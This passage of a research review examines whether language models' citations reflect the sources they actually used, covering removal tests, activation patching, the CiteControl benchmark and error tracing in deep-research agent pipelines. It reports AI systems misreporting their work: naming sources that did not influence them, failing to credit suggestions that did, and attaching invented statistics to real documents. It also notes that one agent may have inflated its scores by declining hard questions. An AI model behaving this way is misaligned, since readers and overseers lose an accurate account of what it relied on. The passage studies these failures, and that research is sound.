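|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

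None of the agents was detectably better than the model it came from. R-Search had a higher rate on all four sets, but the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth, where it was 3.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

The study could reliably detect a change of about seven points, half of Qwen2.5-7B's rate on Natural Questions, but it could have missed a smaller improvement. For Search-R1 on that dataset, the confidence interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so a large relative improvement is still possible.

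The experiment also gave every model the same five passages and did not allow further searching, although the agents had learned to search in several rounds. This kept differences in search skill from affecting the results, but it may have changed how the agents behaved. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. If it tended to decline questions whose answers were hard to support with citations, its citation results look better than they should.

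The study also lacked a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it can't isolate the effect of the reward. Still, the result fits how the agents were rewarded, and Khan and Bhuyan propose adding a penalty for citations that follow planted words.

### Changing or removing the source

A more direct test is to change or remove the cited passage, which the planting test leaves intact, and see whether the claim changes.

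*Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a test that replaces a value with a false one throughout the retrieved passages, including their titles. The model used the passages if it reports the false value, and relied on memory if it still reports the original. The test discards cases in which the model gives both values or neither, and excludes questions that contain the value.

For the question about the capital of Germany, the researchers could change "Berlin" to "Hamburg" in every passage. A model that still answered "Berlin" would count as answering from memory. But it might normally take such facts from its documents and reject only a value that conflicts with its training. The test could overstate how often the model ignores its sources when they are correct.

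Removing a passage avoids this conflict, but testing every passage or sentence separately takes many runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduced the number with ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences. After each removal, it measures the probability p that the model would write the original statement. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

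Here d is the number of sentences, and v₁ is 1 if the first sentence is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight w₁ estimates how much that sentence raised the chance of the model making the statement, and b is a constant. The fitting method sets most weights to zero because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and 32 random removals were enough to identify the two sentences mainly responsible for the statement. Removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 runs.

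Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models, with tasks that included answering questions and summarising news. They removed the sentences that each method ranked highest and measured how much the statement's probability fell. Removing ContextCite's choices lowered it more than removing those of a method that ranked sentences by how close their meaning was to the statement. Similarity is therefore an imperfect guide to influence, even though systems that add references afterwards often rely on it.

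A removal test can miss some kinds of use. If two papers report the same result, the model may still make the claim when either one is removed. A source may also make a model more confident without changing its answer. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that combines a citation check with a removal test, and it treats citations as evidence of "claimed use, not confirmed influence". Its tests used a model with only 3 billion parameters and matched citations to whole documents by title.

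### Whether models can report what they used

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether a model can simply state which sources affected its answer, judging its statements by whether removing the information changed the answer. They gave eleven leading commercial models 1,708 questions on trivia and common misconceptions, each with an answer suggested by a user. They asked each model to end by naming any supplied information that its answer depended on.

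The researchers counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when shown the suggestion, but in at most one of four attempts without it. They counted the suggestion as making no difference if the model did not give the suggested answer when shown the suggestion, or if it gave that answer in at least three of the four attempts without it.

| Model | Credited an influential suggestion | Credited a suggestion that made no difference |
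|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion less than a third of the time. GPT-5 mini did so more often, but it credited suggestions almost as often when they made no difference.

Models may treat scientific papers differently from a user's suggestions. In a smaller test with science questions and passages that argued for a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B credited the passage in 98% of cases where the passage had changed its answer and in 65% of cases where it had not. The main error here was crediting passages that had no effect on the answer. Training on examples labelled by the removal test cut the rate of this error from 65% to between 21% and 38%, while the rate of correct credit fell from 98% to between 86% and 92%.

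Zhou and colleagues still regard running the model again without the source as the better standard, but that takes extra runs for every source, and their procedure needs eight additional answers when there are two sources. A reader who has only the finished answer can't run this test, and even a developer may find it hard to remove one document from an agent's long record of searches without changing the rest of the task.

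In legal reasoning, too, a model may cite a source without using it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, required seven open-weight models to name the legal authority behind each verdict. The models named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of outputs. But when the researchers substituted another authority and kept the facts the same, the verdict changed in 0% to 76.7% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark.

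Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been right, because two authorities can lead to the same outcome. On the benchmark with the lowest rates, the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent and left the surrounding legal text unchanged, so a model could still have reasoned from that text. The results show that naming an authority is weak evidence that a model relied on it, but they don't give a precise rate of unfaithful reasoning.

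### What happens inside the model

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) directly examines what leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to cite.

Each question asked for one fact, and the model answered it twice, once with a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence of the same form about a different subject. Its instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

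Right after "Kampala", the model could write an opening square bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. Before choosing, a model gives every possible next symbol a score, called a logit. Van Dort and Heuss measured the preference for citing by subtracting the full stop's logit from the bracket's.

They then used a technique called activation patching. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces sets of numbers, or activations, for every word or part of a word. Activation patching copies some of these numbers from one run into the other. The effect of copying from the relevant run into the irrelevant one is:

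score = (preference after patching − preference in the irrelevant run) / (preference in the relevant run − preference in the irrelevant run)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the preference for citing. In an invented example, the preference is 4 in the relevant run and −2 in the irrelevant one. A patch that raises it from −2 to 1 has a score of 3/6, or 0.5. The researchers also copied activations in the opposite direction to find components that the model needs in order to cite.

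### Matching names and the decision to cite

The decision to cite depended largely on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. In the example, an early part of the model processed "Uganda" in the document, and the resulting signal reached "Uganda" in the question. The question was worded identically in both runs, but copying the activations at that one word was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. The model seems to mark a name in the question if the document has already mentioned it.

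Many components in the middle layers then contributed to the decision. One of the most important was L15H8, an attention head (a component that carries information from one part of the text to another) in layer 15. Replacing this head's output with its output from the irrelevant run removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. No single component restored nearly as much by itself; typical gains were 10% to 30%. Citing therefore seems to require several signals together, so losing one can prevent a citation.

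If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it, Van Dort and Heuss expected the activations at the answer word, "Kampala", to be central. Those activations were not among the strongest influences. Some later layers did have effects at that position, but these are hard to interpret. The model computes the next symbol there, so signals from elsewhere must reach that position whether or not the answer came from the document.

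The researchers suggest that the model can choose a citation through a shortcut that runs alongside answering but is separate from it. Their evidence for name matching is stronger than their evidence for this separation, because they did not trace how the model produced the answer and so could not compare the two processes.

Comparing names was also enough to follow the test's instructions correctly, because the relevant document always named the subject of the question and the irrelevant one named something else. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would have shown whether the model checks more than names. The planting test comes closer to this, and in that test the models sometimes cited a passage that shared only a few words with the claim.

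### Steering the citations

Van Dort and Heuss tested whether these components controlled citing by scaling the components' outputs. Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of the components needed for citing by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy.

Over the full set of one-fact questions, however, strengthening the components' outputs increased both correct and unwarranted citations. Scaling the outputs by a factor of 1.1 gave the best balance. The components therefore seem to control how readily the model cites, rather than specifically how well it tells good sources from bad ones.

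The same intervention also had some effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. The share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4% across 6,808 questions, but nearly all the answers still failed. Some of those may have cited the right documents in a format that wasn't counted, such as "from Document 1".

These experiments covered one model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models, or models trained specifically to cite, may work differently. The patching tests used one-fact questions with a single sentence template and one document at a time, so they show what makes the model add a citation, but not how it chooses among several papers. Activation patching also identifies important components, but not the path information takes between them.

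### Whether use matters to the reader

To check a fact, a reader needs only a source that supports it, whether or not the model used that source, but working out why a model gave an answer requires knowing what influenced it. Worledge and colleagues list question answering and fact-checking among the uses that require only support, while finding the cause of a model's errors requires evidence of both support and influence.

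Suppose a hospital's system recommends a dose and cites a treatment guideline, and a check confirms that the guideline supports the dose. The hospital then updates the guideline to a version that recommends a lower dose. The model's advice should change if it had been using the guideline, but it may keep recommending the old dose if it had been answering from memory and adding the citation afterwards. Before the update, only a test of whether the model used the guideline could have revealed this risk.

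Whether the model used the source also affects how much its answer adds to the evidence a reader already has. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's agreement with a user offers some independent confirmation if the model would have given the same answer anyway. If it gave that answer only because the user suggested it, its agreement adds nothing. Similarly, a model that simply repeats a paper's finding is not a second piece of evidence for it, even if the citation is faithful.

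Readers in law or medicine who can't easily judge whether a source supports a claim can't rely instead on evidence that the model used the source, because a model can use a paper and still misread it. Wallat and colleagues include support in their definition of a faithful citation, so these readers can't establish faithfulness without establishing support.

Finding out which passages a model used can still help with fact-checking, because it can show a checker where to look. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B judge whether its own answers were correct, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better when it saw only the sentences that had most influenced the answer than when it saw the whole context.

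How a model chooses its citations also matters to readers who care only whether the cited source supports the claim. A model that relies partly on names that also appear in the claim may cite a paper that is about the right drug or disease but does not contain the claimed finding. This could explain some wrong-paper citations, although neither the planting tests nor the activation study used scientific papers. It would not easily explain the ophthalmology paper cited for vaccine efficacy, which shared no subject with the claim.

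## Citations for conclusions that take several steps

A model that chooses citations partly by matching words will usually find the document that contains its answer. It can more easily miss a document that supplied an earlier step, because that document may not contain any of the answer's words.

Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 states that Kinshasa is the capital, and document 4 reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A complete answer cites both documents. Document 4 is the obvious one to cite because only it contains the date, but a reader also needs document 2 to confirm that Kinshasa is the city in the question.

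Buchmann and Gurevych separate two kinds of error. In a response failure, no combination of the documents supports the answer, as when the model gives a wrong date. In a citation failure, the answer is valid but the cited evidence is incomplete, as when the model gives the right date but cites only some of the documents needed to support it. If a citation score counts both errors, a low score could mean that the model cites badly or that it answers badly.

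### Two papers that support a claim together

The same problem can arise in science. In an invented example, a model writes that the bacterium that turned Lake Orrin red cannot grow above 40 °C, and cites two papers. Paper F identifies the bacterium in the lake as strain K7 but does not discuss temperature. Paper G reports that K7 stops growing above 40 °C but does not mention the lake. Together they support the claim, although neither states it.

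A grader that reads one paper at a time would mark both citations wrong, because paper F doesn't give a temperature limit and paper G doesn't link its bacterium to the lake. A grader that reads them together, as ALCE does for recall, would accept the claim. The result also depends on how the model writes the sentence. If it had written that the lake's bacterium was K7, citing F, and that K7 stops growing above 40 °C, citing G, each citation would have passed on its own.

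Several studies grade one source at a time. At TREC, systems could cite up to 20 passages for each sentence, but GPT-4o graded the sentence against only one. Thakur and colleagues had also tried giving it several passages at once, and their informal impression was that it did better with one. In *InsightRAG* (2026), a study of AI-written scientific surveys, the model judge receives one claim and the full text of one cited paper. It can answer "partially supported", which the study counts as support. This would give credit to some papers that support a claim only in combination, but it would also give credit to a paper that covers half a claim when nothing covers the other half.

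Jeong's judges also read one record at a time. Some of the many citations they rated as partial support, and perhaps a few they rated as wrong papers, may have soundly supported the conclusion when combined with another citation. The audit cannot show how many.

Reading the sources together is harder for a model judge. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 automatic graders on claims that needed different kinds of support. GPT-4o scored 0.68 out of 1 when a single citation was enough, 0.59 when the claim followed from a chain of facts, and 0.47 when it combined several facts about a shared entity. Llama-3.1-70B, however, scored about 0.55 on all three. Graders often accepted incomplete evidence as full support, so they might pass an answer that cited only document 4 for the date of the coup. Newer models may do better.

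People can judge whether a set of sources together supports an answer, but it takes time. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two reviewers divided 96 answers about patients between them and decided whether the cited records together fully supported each one. They could also see documents that the system had retrieved but not cited, so they could tell whether it had failed to find the missing evidence or had found it and left it out.

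### Other reasons to cite several sources

An answer may also cite two papers because each supports the claim independently. If one is wrong, the claim still has some support, whereas the claim about Lake Orrin needs both papers. A rule that every cited source must support the claim on its own works for independent confirmation but not for joint support.

The number of citations doesn't show which of the two kinds of support an answer has, if either. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, several cited web addresses traced back to the same original source.

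Combining papers can also produce a hypothesis instead of a finding. One question in *PathAnchor* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is whether a protective mouthguard could also measure its own deformation using a strain-sensing film. In one paper, a mouthguard reduced the strain reaching the front teeth by more than 55%. In another, a film measured strain over a 44% range. Neither paper tested the film in a mouthguard, so the right answer cites both and presents the combination as a proposed design. The Lake Orrin claim is safer because both papers concern the same strain. A grader therefore has to check the reasoning that connects the sources as well as their contents.

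Chen and colleagues tested six systems on 60 questions about single papers and 60 that spanned several papers. Every system did worse on the second group. The best system's score fell from 91.9% to 73.3%, and its unsupported claims rose from about 0.6 to 2.0 per answer. The score combined correctness with the quality of the evidence, so it does not show how much of the fall came from bad answers and how much from bad citations.

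### The CiteControl benchmark

Buchmann and Gurevych built CiteControl to separate these effects. Each question has an answer that a program can check and a known list of documents that a complete citation must include, so the benchmark does not need a model judge. With each question, the model receives 20 documents, most of them distractors. The questions come from four datasets.

| Dataset | Questions | Documents needed | Where the answer appears |
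|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | Short factual questions | 1 | In the needed document |
| BoolQ-M | Yes-or-no questions about invented people and things | 1 | Not stated word for word |
| MuSiQue | Questions with two to four steps, based on Wikipedia | 2 to 4 | In the document for the last step |
| NeoQA | Two-step questions and questions about the time between two events, based on fictional news | 2 | In one article for two-step questions, in neither for time spans |

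For each question, recall is the share of the needed documents that the model cites:

recall = needed documents among the first k citations / all needed documents

Here k is the number of needed documents plus one. This limit stops a model from scoring well by citing everything. Buchmann and Gurevych then compute filtered recall, which is the average recall over only the questions the model answered correctly. In the coup example, a model that gives the right date but cites only document 4 has a recall of 50%. If it wrongly answers "1960", filtered recall excludes the question.

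The evaluation covered 18 models from five families. On MuSiQue, each model was instructed to cite every paragraph needed to verify its answer, so a model that left one out had not followed its instructions. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | RepliQA, correct answers | BoolQ-M, correct answers | MuSiQue, all answers | MuSiQue, correct answers | NeoQA, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
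| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 80.2% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.6% | 99.9% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6% | 100% | 66.2% | 74.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 62.5% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2% | 98.8% | 41.1% | 49.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4% | 44.6% | 10.0% | 14.1% | 8.6% |

When one document was enough to answer a question, every model with more than 3 billion parameters had a filtered recall above 95%. All the models did worse on questions that needed several documents.

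GPT-5.2's average of 87.0% does not show how many answers had incomplete citations. The model answered 68.6% of the 2,417 MuSiQue questions correctly, or about 1,658, but in 504 of these (30%) its citations did not cover all the needed documents. For Qwen3-32B, the share was about 52%.

Most of these failures were omissions. GPT-5.2's incomplete answers were missing one citation on average. About 89% of the citations they did include were correct, so a reader who checked only those would usually find nothing wrong.

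### Why models miss the earlier steps

Recall was highest for the document that contained the final answer and fell sharply for the documents before it. Buchmann and Gurevych also measured how many of the correct answer's words appeared in each MuSiQue document.

| Document | Share of the answer's words it contains |
|---|---|
| Last step | 97% |
| One step earlier | 12% |
| Two steps earlier | 8% |
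| Three steps earlier | 7% |
| Not needed | 10% |

The answer's words alone don't distinguish a document for an earlier step from an irrelevant one. The question can provide better clues. In the coup example, the question and document 2 both mention the DR Congo. Dragon, a search program that received the question and the correct answer, found 70.4% of the needed MuSiQue documents. That was a larger share than 13 of the 18 models cited, although the models' figures cover only the questions they answered correctly. Dragon also found the document three steps back more often than the one two steps back. Because of such differences, the paper's repair method, Citention, combines several ways of choosing citations.

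A lack of shared words can't be the whole explanation. The word "yes" almost never appears in the document that supports it, yet the larger models cited the right document for nearly every correct BoolQ-M answer. On NeoQA, most models also cited more of the needed articles for questions about time spans, where neither article contains the answer, than for two-step questions, where one does. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one document obviously matches the answer, the model cites it and is less likely to cite the other. This would fit van Dort and Heuss's finding that matching names strongly influenced whether a small model cited at all.

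Alternatively, the model may never have used the earlier document. *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of four-step questions, notes growing evidence that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts. Most models learn in training that Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo, so they could answer the question from document 4 alone. The missing citation would matter little to the many readers who also know this, but it would matter much more if the missing step were the identity of a bacterium.

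One result from CiteControl counts against this explanation. If models skipped documents because they already had the information, their citations should have been worse on questions they could answer without any documents, but on MuSiQue they were better. However, this comparison tested whether the model could give the final answer from memory, and a model might know one step without knowing the final answer. Questions that a model can answer from memory may also be easier in other ways.

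The order of the documents can also affect which ones are cited. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested two small open-weight models on biomedical questions with about five documents each. The first two documents received 81.8% of the citations, compared with 40% under an even spread. Some documents may have repeated the same evidence, so leaving one out was not necessarily an error.

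The position of evidence in the input can also cause response failures. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang (2026) tested five models on MuSiQue and NeoQA and found that accuracy fell to the level expected for the piece of evidence that was hardest for the model to notice. A model that overlooks one document can therefore get the answer wrong as well as the citations.

In longer projects, an assistant may also reuse a conclusion from an earlier conversation without the sources behind it. *DuSE-Bench* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 tasks, 700 of which required information from both earlier dialogue and documents. It defines a complete evidence set as original passages and messages that together justify the answer, all of them necessary. Responses with correct content often lacked complete citations. The benchmark accepts alternative sets, which is fairer than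 CiteControl's single list when two documents supply the same step.

### Correct answers and complete citations

In CiteControl, citations were generally better when the answer was correct. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.2's recall was 80.2% for all answers and 87.0% for correct ones, which implies about 65% for incorrect ones. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding figures were 62.5%, 76.1% and about 46%.

The association between correct answers and better citations does not show that correctness causes the better citations. A model that overlooks a document is likely to answer wrongly and omit the citation. Questions with more steps are also harder to answer and require more citations, so the correct answers probably include a larger share of easy questions. Comparing questions with the same number of steps would help separate these effects.

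On NeoQA, however, four models had slightly lower recall on correct answers than on all answers. NeoQA offers six possible answers to each question, and GPT-5.2 chose the right one 46.7% of the time without seeing any articles. Some correct answers may therefore be guesses, which need not have good citations.

Jeong's test of 879 biomedical answers found no detectable link between wrong-paper citations and grounding. This doesn't contradict CiteControl, partly because the two studies count different errors. The table shows how each study would treat four sets of citations for the date of the coup, assuming that the judge in an audit like Jeong's recognises what document 2 contributes and that document 3 contributes nothing.

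| Documents cited | Recall in CiteControl | Wrong sources in an audit like Jeong's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 100% | 0 |
| 4 | 50% | 0 |
| 2, 4 and 3 | 100% | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 50% | 1 |

An audit of existing citations can't detect a missing one. CiteControl's recall allows one extra citation without penalty, so one wrong source doesn't lower the score if the model also cites every source it needs. A model could therefore omit fewer sources when it answers correctly and still add wrong ones just as often.

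The tasks also differ. CiteControl's models chose from 20 numbered documents that always included the needed evidence, so finding the answer and finding the citation were closely related. Jeong's agents had to find or remember their evidence and then write out an identifier, which can be wrong even when the answer is good. Jeong also tested for grounding rather than correctness.

Finally, the studies compare different units. A CiteControl answer contains one short claim, so its correctness and its citations concern the same statement. Jeong compared whole answers, which can contain many claims. Buchmann and Gurevych also report a strong correlation (0.745) between answer scores and filtered recall across models and datasets. That correlation mainly shows that stronger models do better on both measures and that some datasets are easier on both. It does not show that the correct claims in a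 model's long answer are the ones with complete citations.

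## How citations are lost between search and final report

In CiteControl, the model that wrote the answer was given all the documents. In a deep research system, the agent that writes the report often works from other agents' notes and may never read the pages it cites. Each time one agent passes text to another, a claim can lose its citation or end up with the wrong one.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced where citations were lost in three open-source systems. One system's report stated that infrastructure makes up roughly 6–7% of assets for large investors linked to public pensions, and about 9% for public pension reserve funds. It cited a real OECD report on pension investment that does not support these figures. The system had found them in other documents.

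### The agents that handle a claim

The three systems were NVIDIA's AI-Q, ModelScope's MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 they held the top three places among open-source systems on the leaderboard of DeepResearch Bench. They divide the work in similar ways:

- A searcher condenses web pages into extracts or summaries.
- A researcher combines search results into notes, usually with citations.
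- An orchestrator gives the other agents their tasks and turns their work into the final report.

AI-Q also has a planner that outlines the report, and MS-Agent has a reporter that drafts its report one chapter at a time before the orchestrator edits it. According to NVIDIA's *Deep Researcher Agent*, AI-Q's orchestrator looks for gaps in its draft and sends the researcher to find more material, with two rounds of research by default. A claim can therefore go through several drafts even after it reaches the orchestrator.

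Agents in the same system may run on different models. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 for the orchestrator and planner but a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano 30B, for the researcher. MS-Agent uses GPT-5 for the orchestrator, GPT-5 mini for the researcher and reporter, and GPT-5 nano for the searcher. Anthropic's 2025 research system used the stronger Claude Opus 4 for the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 for the others, The Decoder reported. TrajectoryKit uses the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b throughout.

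### Testing each agent against its own inputs

An ordinary citation audit could show that the OECD report does not support the pension figures, but not which agent made the mistake. Hirsch and colleagues therefore compared each agent's text only with the material that agent had received. Their test treats this material as accurate and correctly cited, so an agent passes if it repeats another agent's error.

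A model judge, GPT-5 mini, checks one sentence at a time:

1. It copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. If these passages together do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
2. It identifies the citations that belong to each passage.
3. It sets aside the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is reliance on uncited input.
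4. It identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these do not support the sentence, the error is insufficient citations.

The judge stops at the first error, so each sentence gets one label. The table gives an example of each error from AI-Q.

| Error | What the agent did |
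|---|---|
| Hallucination | The orchestrator added details about a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for food safety. Its inputs did not support them. |
| Reliance on uncited input | The orchestrator explained how people can interpret a type of financial model, using a research note that had no citation. |
| Uncited output | The orchestrator paraphrased a note about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders but dropped the citation to the letter. |
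| Insufficient citations | The researcher wrote that a $1 billion investment by the accounting firm PwC was about 0.5% of annual fee income. It cited a press release that gives the amount but not the percentage. |

A hallucination in this sense can be true. The article cited for the Japanese study discusses some of the added details, so they may have come from the orchestrator's training data.

For extracts copied word for word from a page, the judge checks only whether the full page supports the extract, because an extract can change meaning out of context.

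To check the judge, two people independently labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled any disagreements. The judge matched the resulting labels for 76% of the sentences (kappa 0.62). With so few sentences, the true rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 86%. The two people also disagreed on some sentences (kappa 0.71), so some of the judge's apparent mistakes were probably difficult cases.

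### Which agents made the most mistakes

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each task. They left out sentences that needed no citation. The table shows the share of sampled sentences or extracts with an error.

| Text | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
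| Searcher's summaries of one page | None | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Searcher's summaries of several pages | 62.0% | None | None |
| Planner's outline | 22.0% | None | Not tested |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | None | 61.6% | None |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents made few errors when working from a single page, except in TrajectoryKit, where the error rate was 14.9%. Combining pages seems to be much harder, which may partly explain why Onweller and colleagues found less support for citations after more searching. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of combining pages, because AI-Q's summaries of several pages came from Tavily, a commercial search service, and the other systems' summaries came from different models.

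The type of error also differed between agents. Hallucinations made up 79% of the mistakes by AI-Q's researcher and appeared in about 56% of its sampled sentences. They made up 31% of the orchestrator's mistakes and appeared in about 10% of its sentences. Hirsch and colleagues think the orchestrator hallucinates less because it runs on a stronger model. TrajectoryKit fits this explanation, because it uses one small model throughout and hallucinations were the main error at every stage. Confirming the explanation would require running AI-Q with the same model in every role.

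The tasks covered general subjects such as finance and software, not only science. The analysis also excluded tables, where a report may put many of its numbers. Error rates for scientific literature could be higher or lower.

### Why most errors began with the orchestrator

Hirsch and colleagues then looked only at errors that reached the reader. They found the sentences in each final report that the citations did not adequately support, and applied the five-step test to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator passed, they tested the agent that had supplied the supporting passages, and continued back until they found an error or reached an original page.

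In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator, 14.8% with the researcher and 0.4% with the searcher. The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator, but its rate covers everything in its notes, including material that the report never used. The orchestrator writes the report, so its mistakes go straight into the text.

Citations failed to support 41.3% of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's reports, and the orchestrator made a mistake of its own in 30.9% of sampled sentences. Its mistakes alone could account for about three-quarters of the failures. If the sentences it handled correctly had inherited errors at the researcher's full rate of 70.8%, about 80% of the report's sentences would have failed. Many of the researcher's errors evidently either never reached the report or did no harm there because the cited page still supported the claim.

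The method also assigns more blame to the orchestrator than some other methods would, because it works backwards from the report and stops at the first failing agent it reaches. If the researcher leaves a citation out of a note and the orchestrator uses that note, the method counts the failure only against the orchestrator. Some of the 84.7% may therefore involve earlier mistakes too.

It is also uncertain where the orchestrator got its claims, because the judge checks only whether a source supports a claim, not whether the orchestrator used that source. For example, GPT-5.2 might have written the sentence about Berkshire Hathaway from memory.

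About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations (30% of the orchestrator's 200 errors and 37% of the researcher's 35). Most of the others were citation errors, and missing citations alone made up 48% of the orchestrator's errors. In those cases, the system had cited evidence for the claim earlier but left the citation out of the final report.

The other two systems failed in different ways:

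| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Where the errors began | Hallucinations among the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | Orchestrator 84.7%, researcher 14.8%, searcher 0.4% | About 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | Orchestrator 52.6%, reporter 47.4% | About 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | Orchestrator 100% | 95% |

MS-Agent's agents refer to one another's notes by internal codes, which the orchestrator is supposed to replace with web addresses. It sometimes left the codes in the final report. They mean nothing to a reader, so Hirsch and colleagues did not count them as citations. This fault should be easier to fix than a hallucination.

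TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on the benchmark's measure of overall quality, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

### Three errors that reached the report

The error in the OECD example began with AI-Q's researcher. The figures of 6–7% and 9% were in other documents in its inputs, but the researcher's note attributed them to the OECD survey and cited only the OECD report. The orchestrator then repeated the figures with the same citation.

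The orchestrator passes the five-step test because the researcher's note supports the orchestrator's sentence and the orchestrator kept the note's citation. The researcher passes the first four steps because its inputs contain the figures with citations and its note also has a citation. It fails the fifth step because, when the judge keeps only the passages from the OECD report, nothing supports the figures.

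This is a wrong-paper citation, and it is convincing because an OECD report on pension funds is a natural source for such figures. AI-Q's own citation check would not catch this error. According to NVIDIA, a program compares each cited address with the addresses the system retrieved and removes any citation it cannot match. The check does not test whether the page supports the claim. It can also accept a page the system never retrieved, if that page's address falls under the address of one it did retrieve.

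In another case, the error began with the search summary. The US Space Force had set up an office for the region between the Earth and the Moon. The summary described commitments to share tracking data with NASA, allies and others, and to add it to joint databases, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned these commitments. The researcher repeated some of them and cited the URLs that came with the summary. The orchestrator then shortened the claim and kept the links. Both agents represented their inputs correctly, but the reader still received an invented claim with links to real articles.

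The remaining case concerns Google Kubernetes Engine, a service for running software on groups of computers. The researcher invented a procedure for resizing a group on a schedule, with commands that are not in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator turned this into a general statement that the service could set "scheduled bounds on node pools". That statement is much harder to disprove than the procedure, because a reader could have tried the invented commands and found that they did not work.

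Hirsch and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate different patterns and did not report how common each pattern is.

### Similar errors in other systems

Commercial systems also attach claims to the wrong retrieved document. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, call a claim misattributed if the cited document does not support it but another retrieved document does, as in the OECD case. They tested five commercial systems and one open-source system on 100 questions chosen or altered to provoke errors, so the error rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

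| System | Misattributed claims | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Perplexity | 12.2% | 9.8% |
| Grok | 12.6% | 15.1% |
| Salesforce (open-source) | 21.4% | 10.6% |

Salesforce's system fabricated fewer claims than most but misattributed by far the most, so a system that rarely invents facts can still often cite the wrong sources for them.

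The systems also relied more on documents they found early in a search, even when later ones were more relevant. A good source may therefore have less effect on the report because the system found it late.

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench. With GPT-5 as the judge, they found claims unsupported by the retrieved evidence in 25 of 100 runs of one system and 80 of 100 runs of the other. The systems used different models and designs, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

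AI agents that investigate computer intrusions can also leave retrieved evidence out of their final citations. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested such agents and reports that when they had access to fewer kinds of records, their citations no longer fully supported some findings. In 27.3% of these cases, the agents had retrieved complete evidence but cited only part of it.

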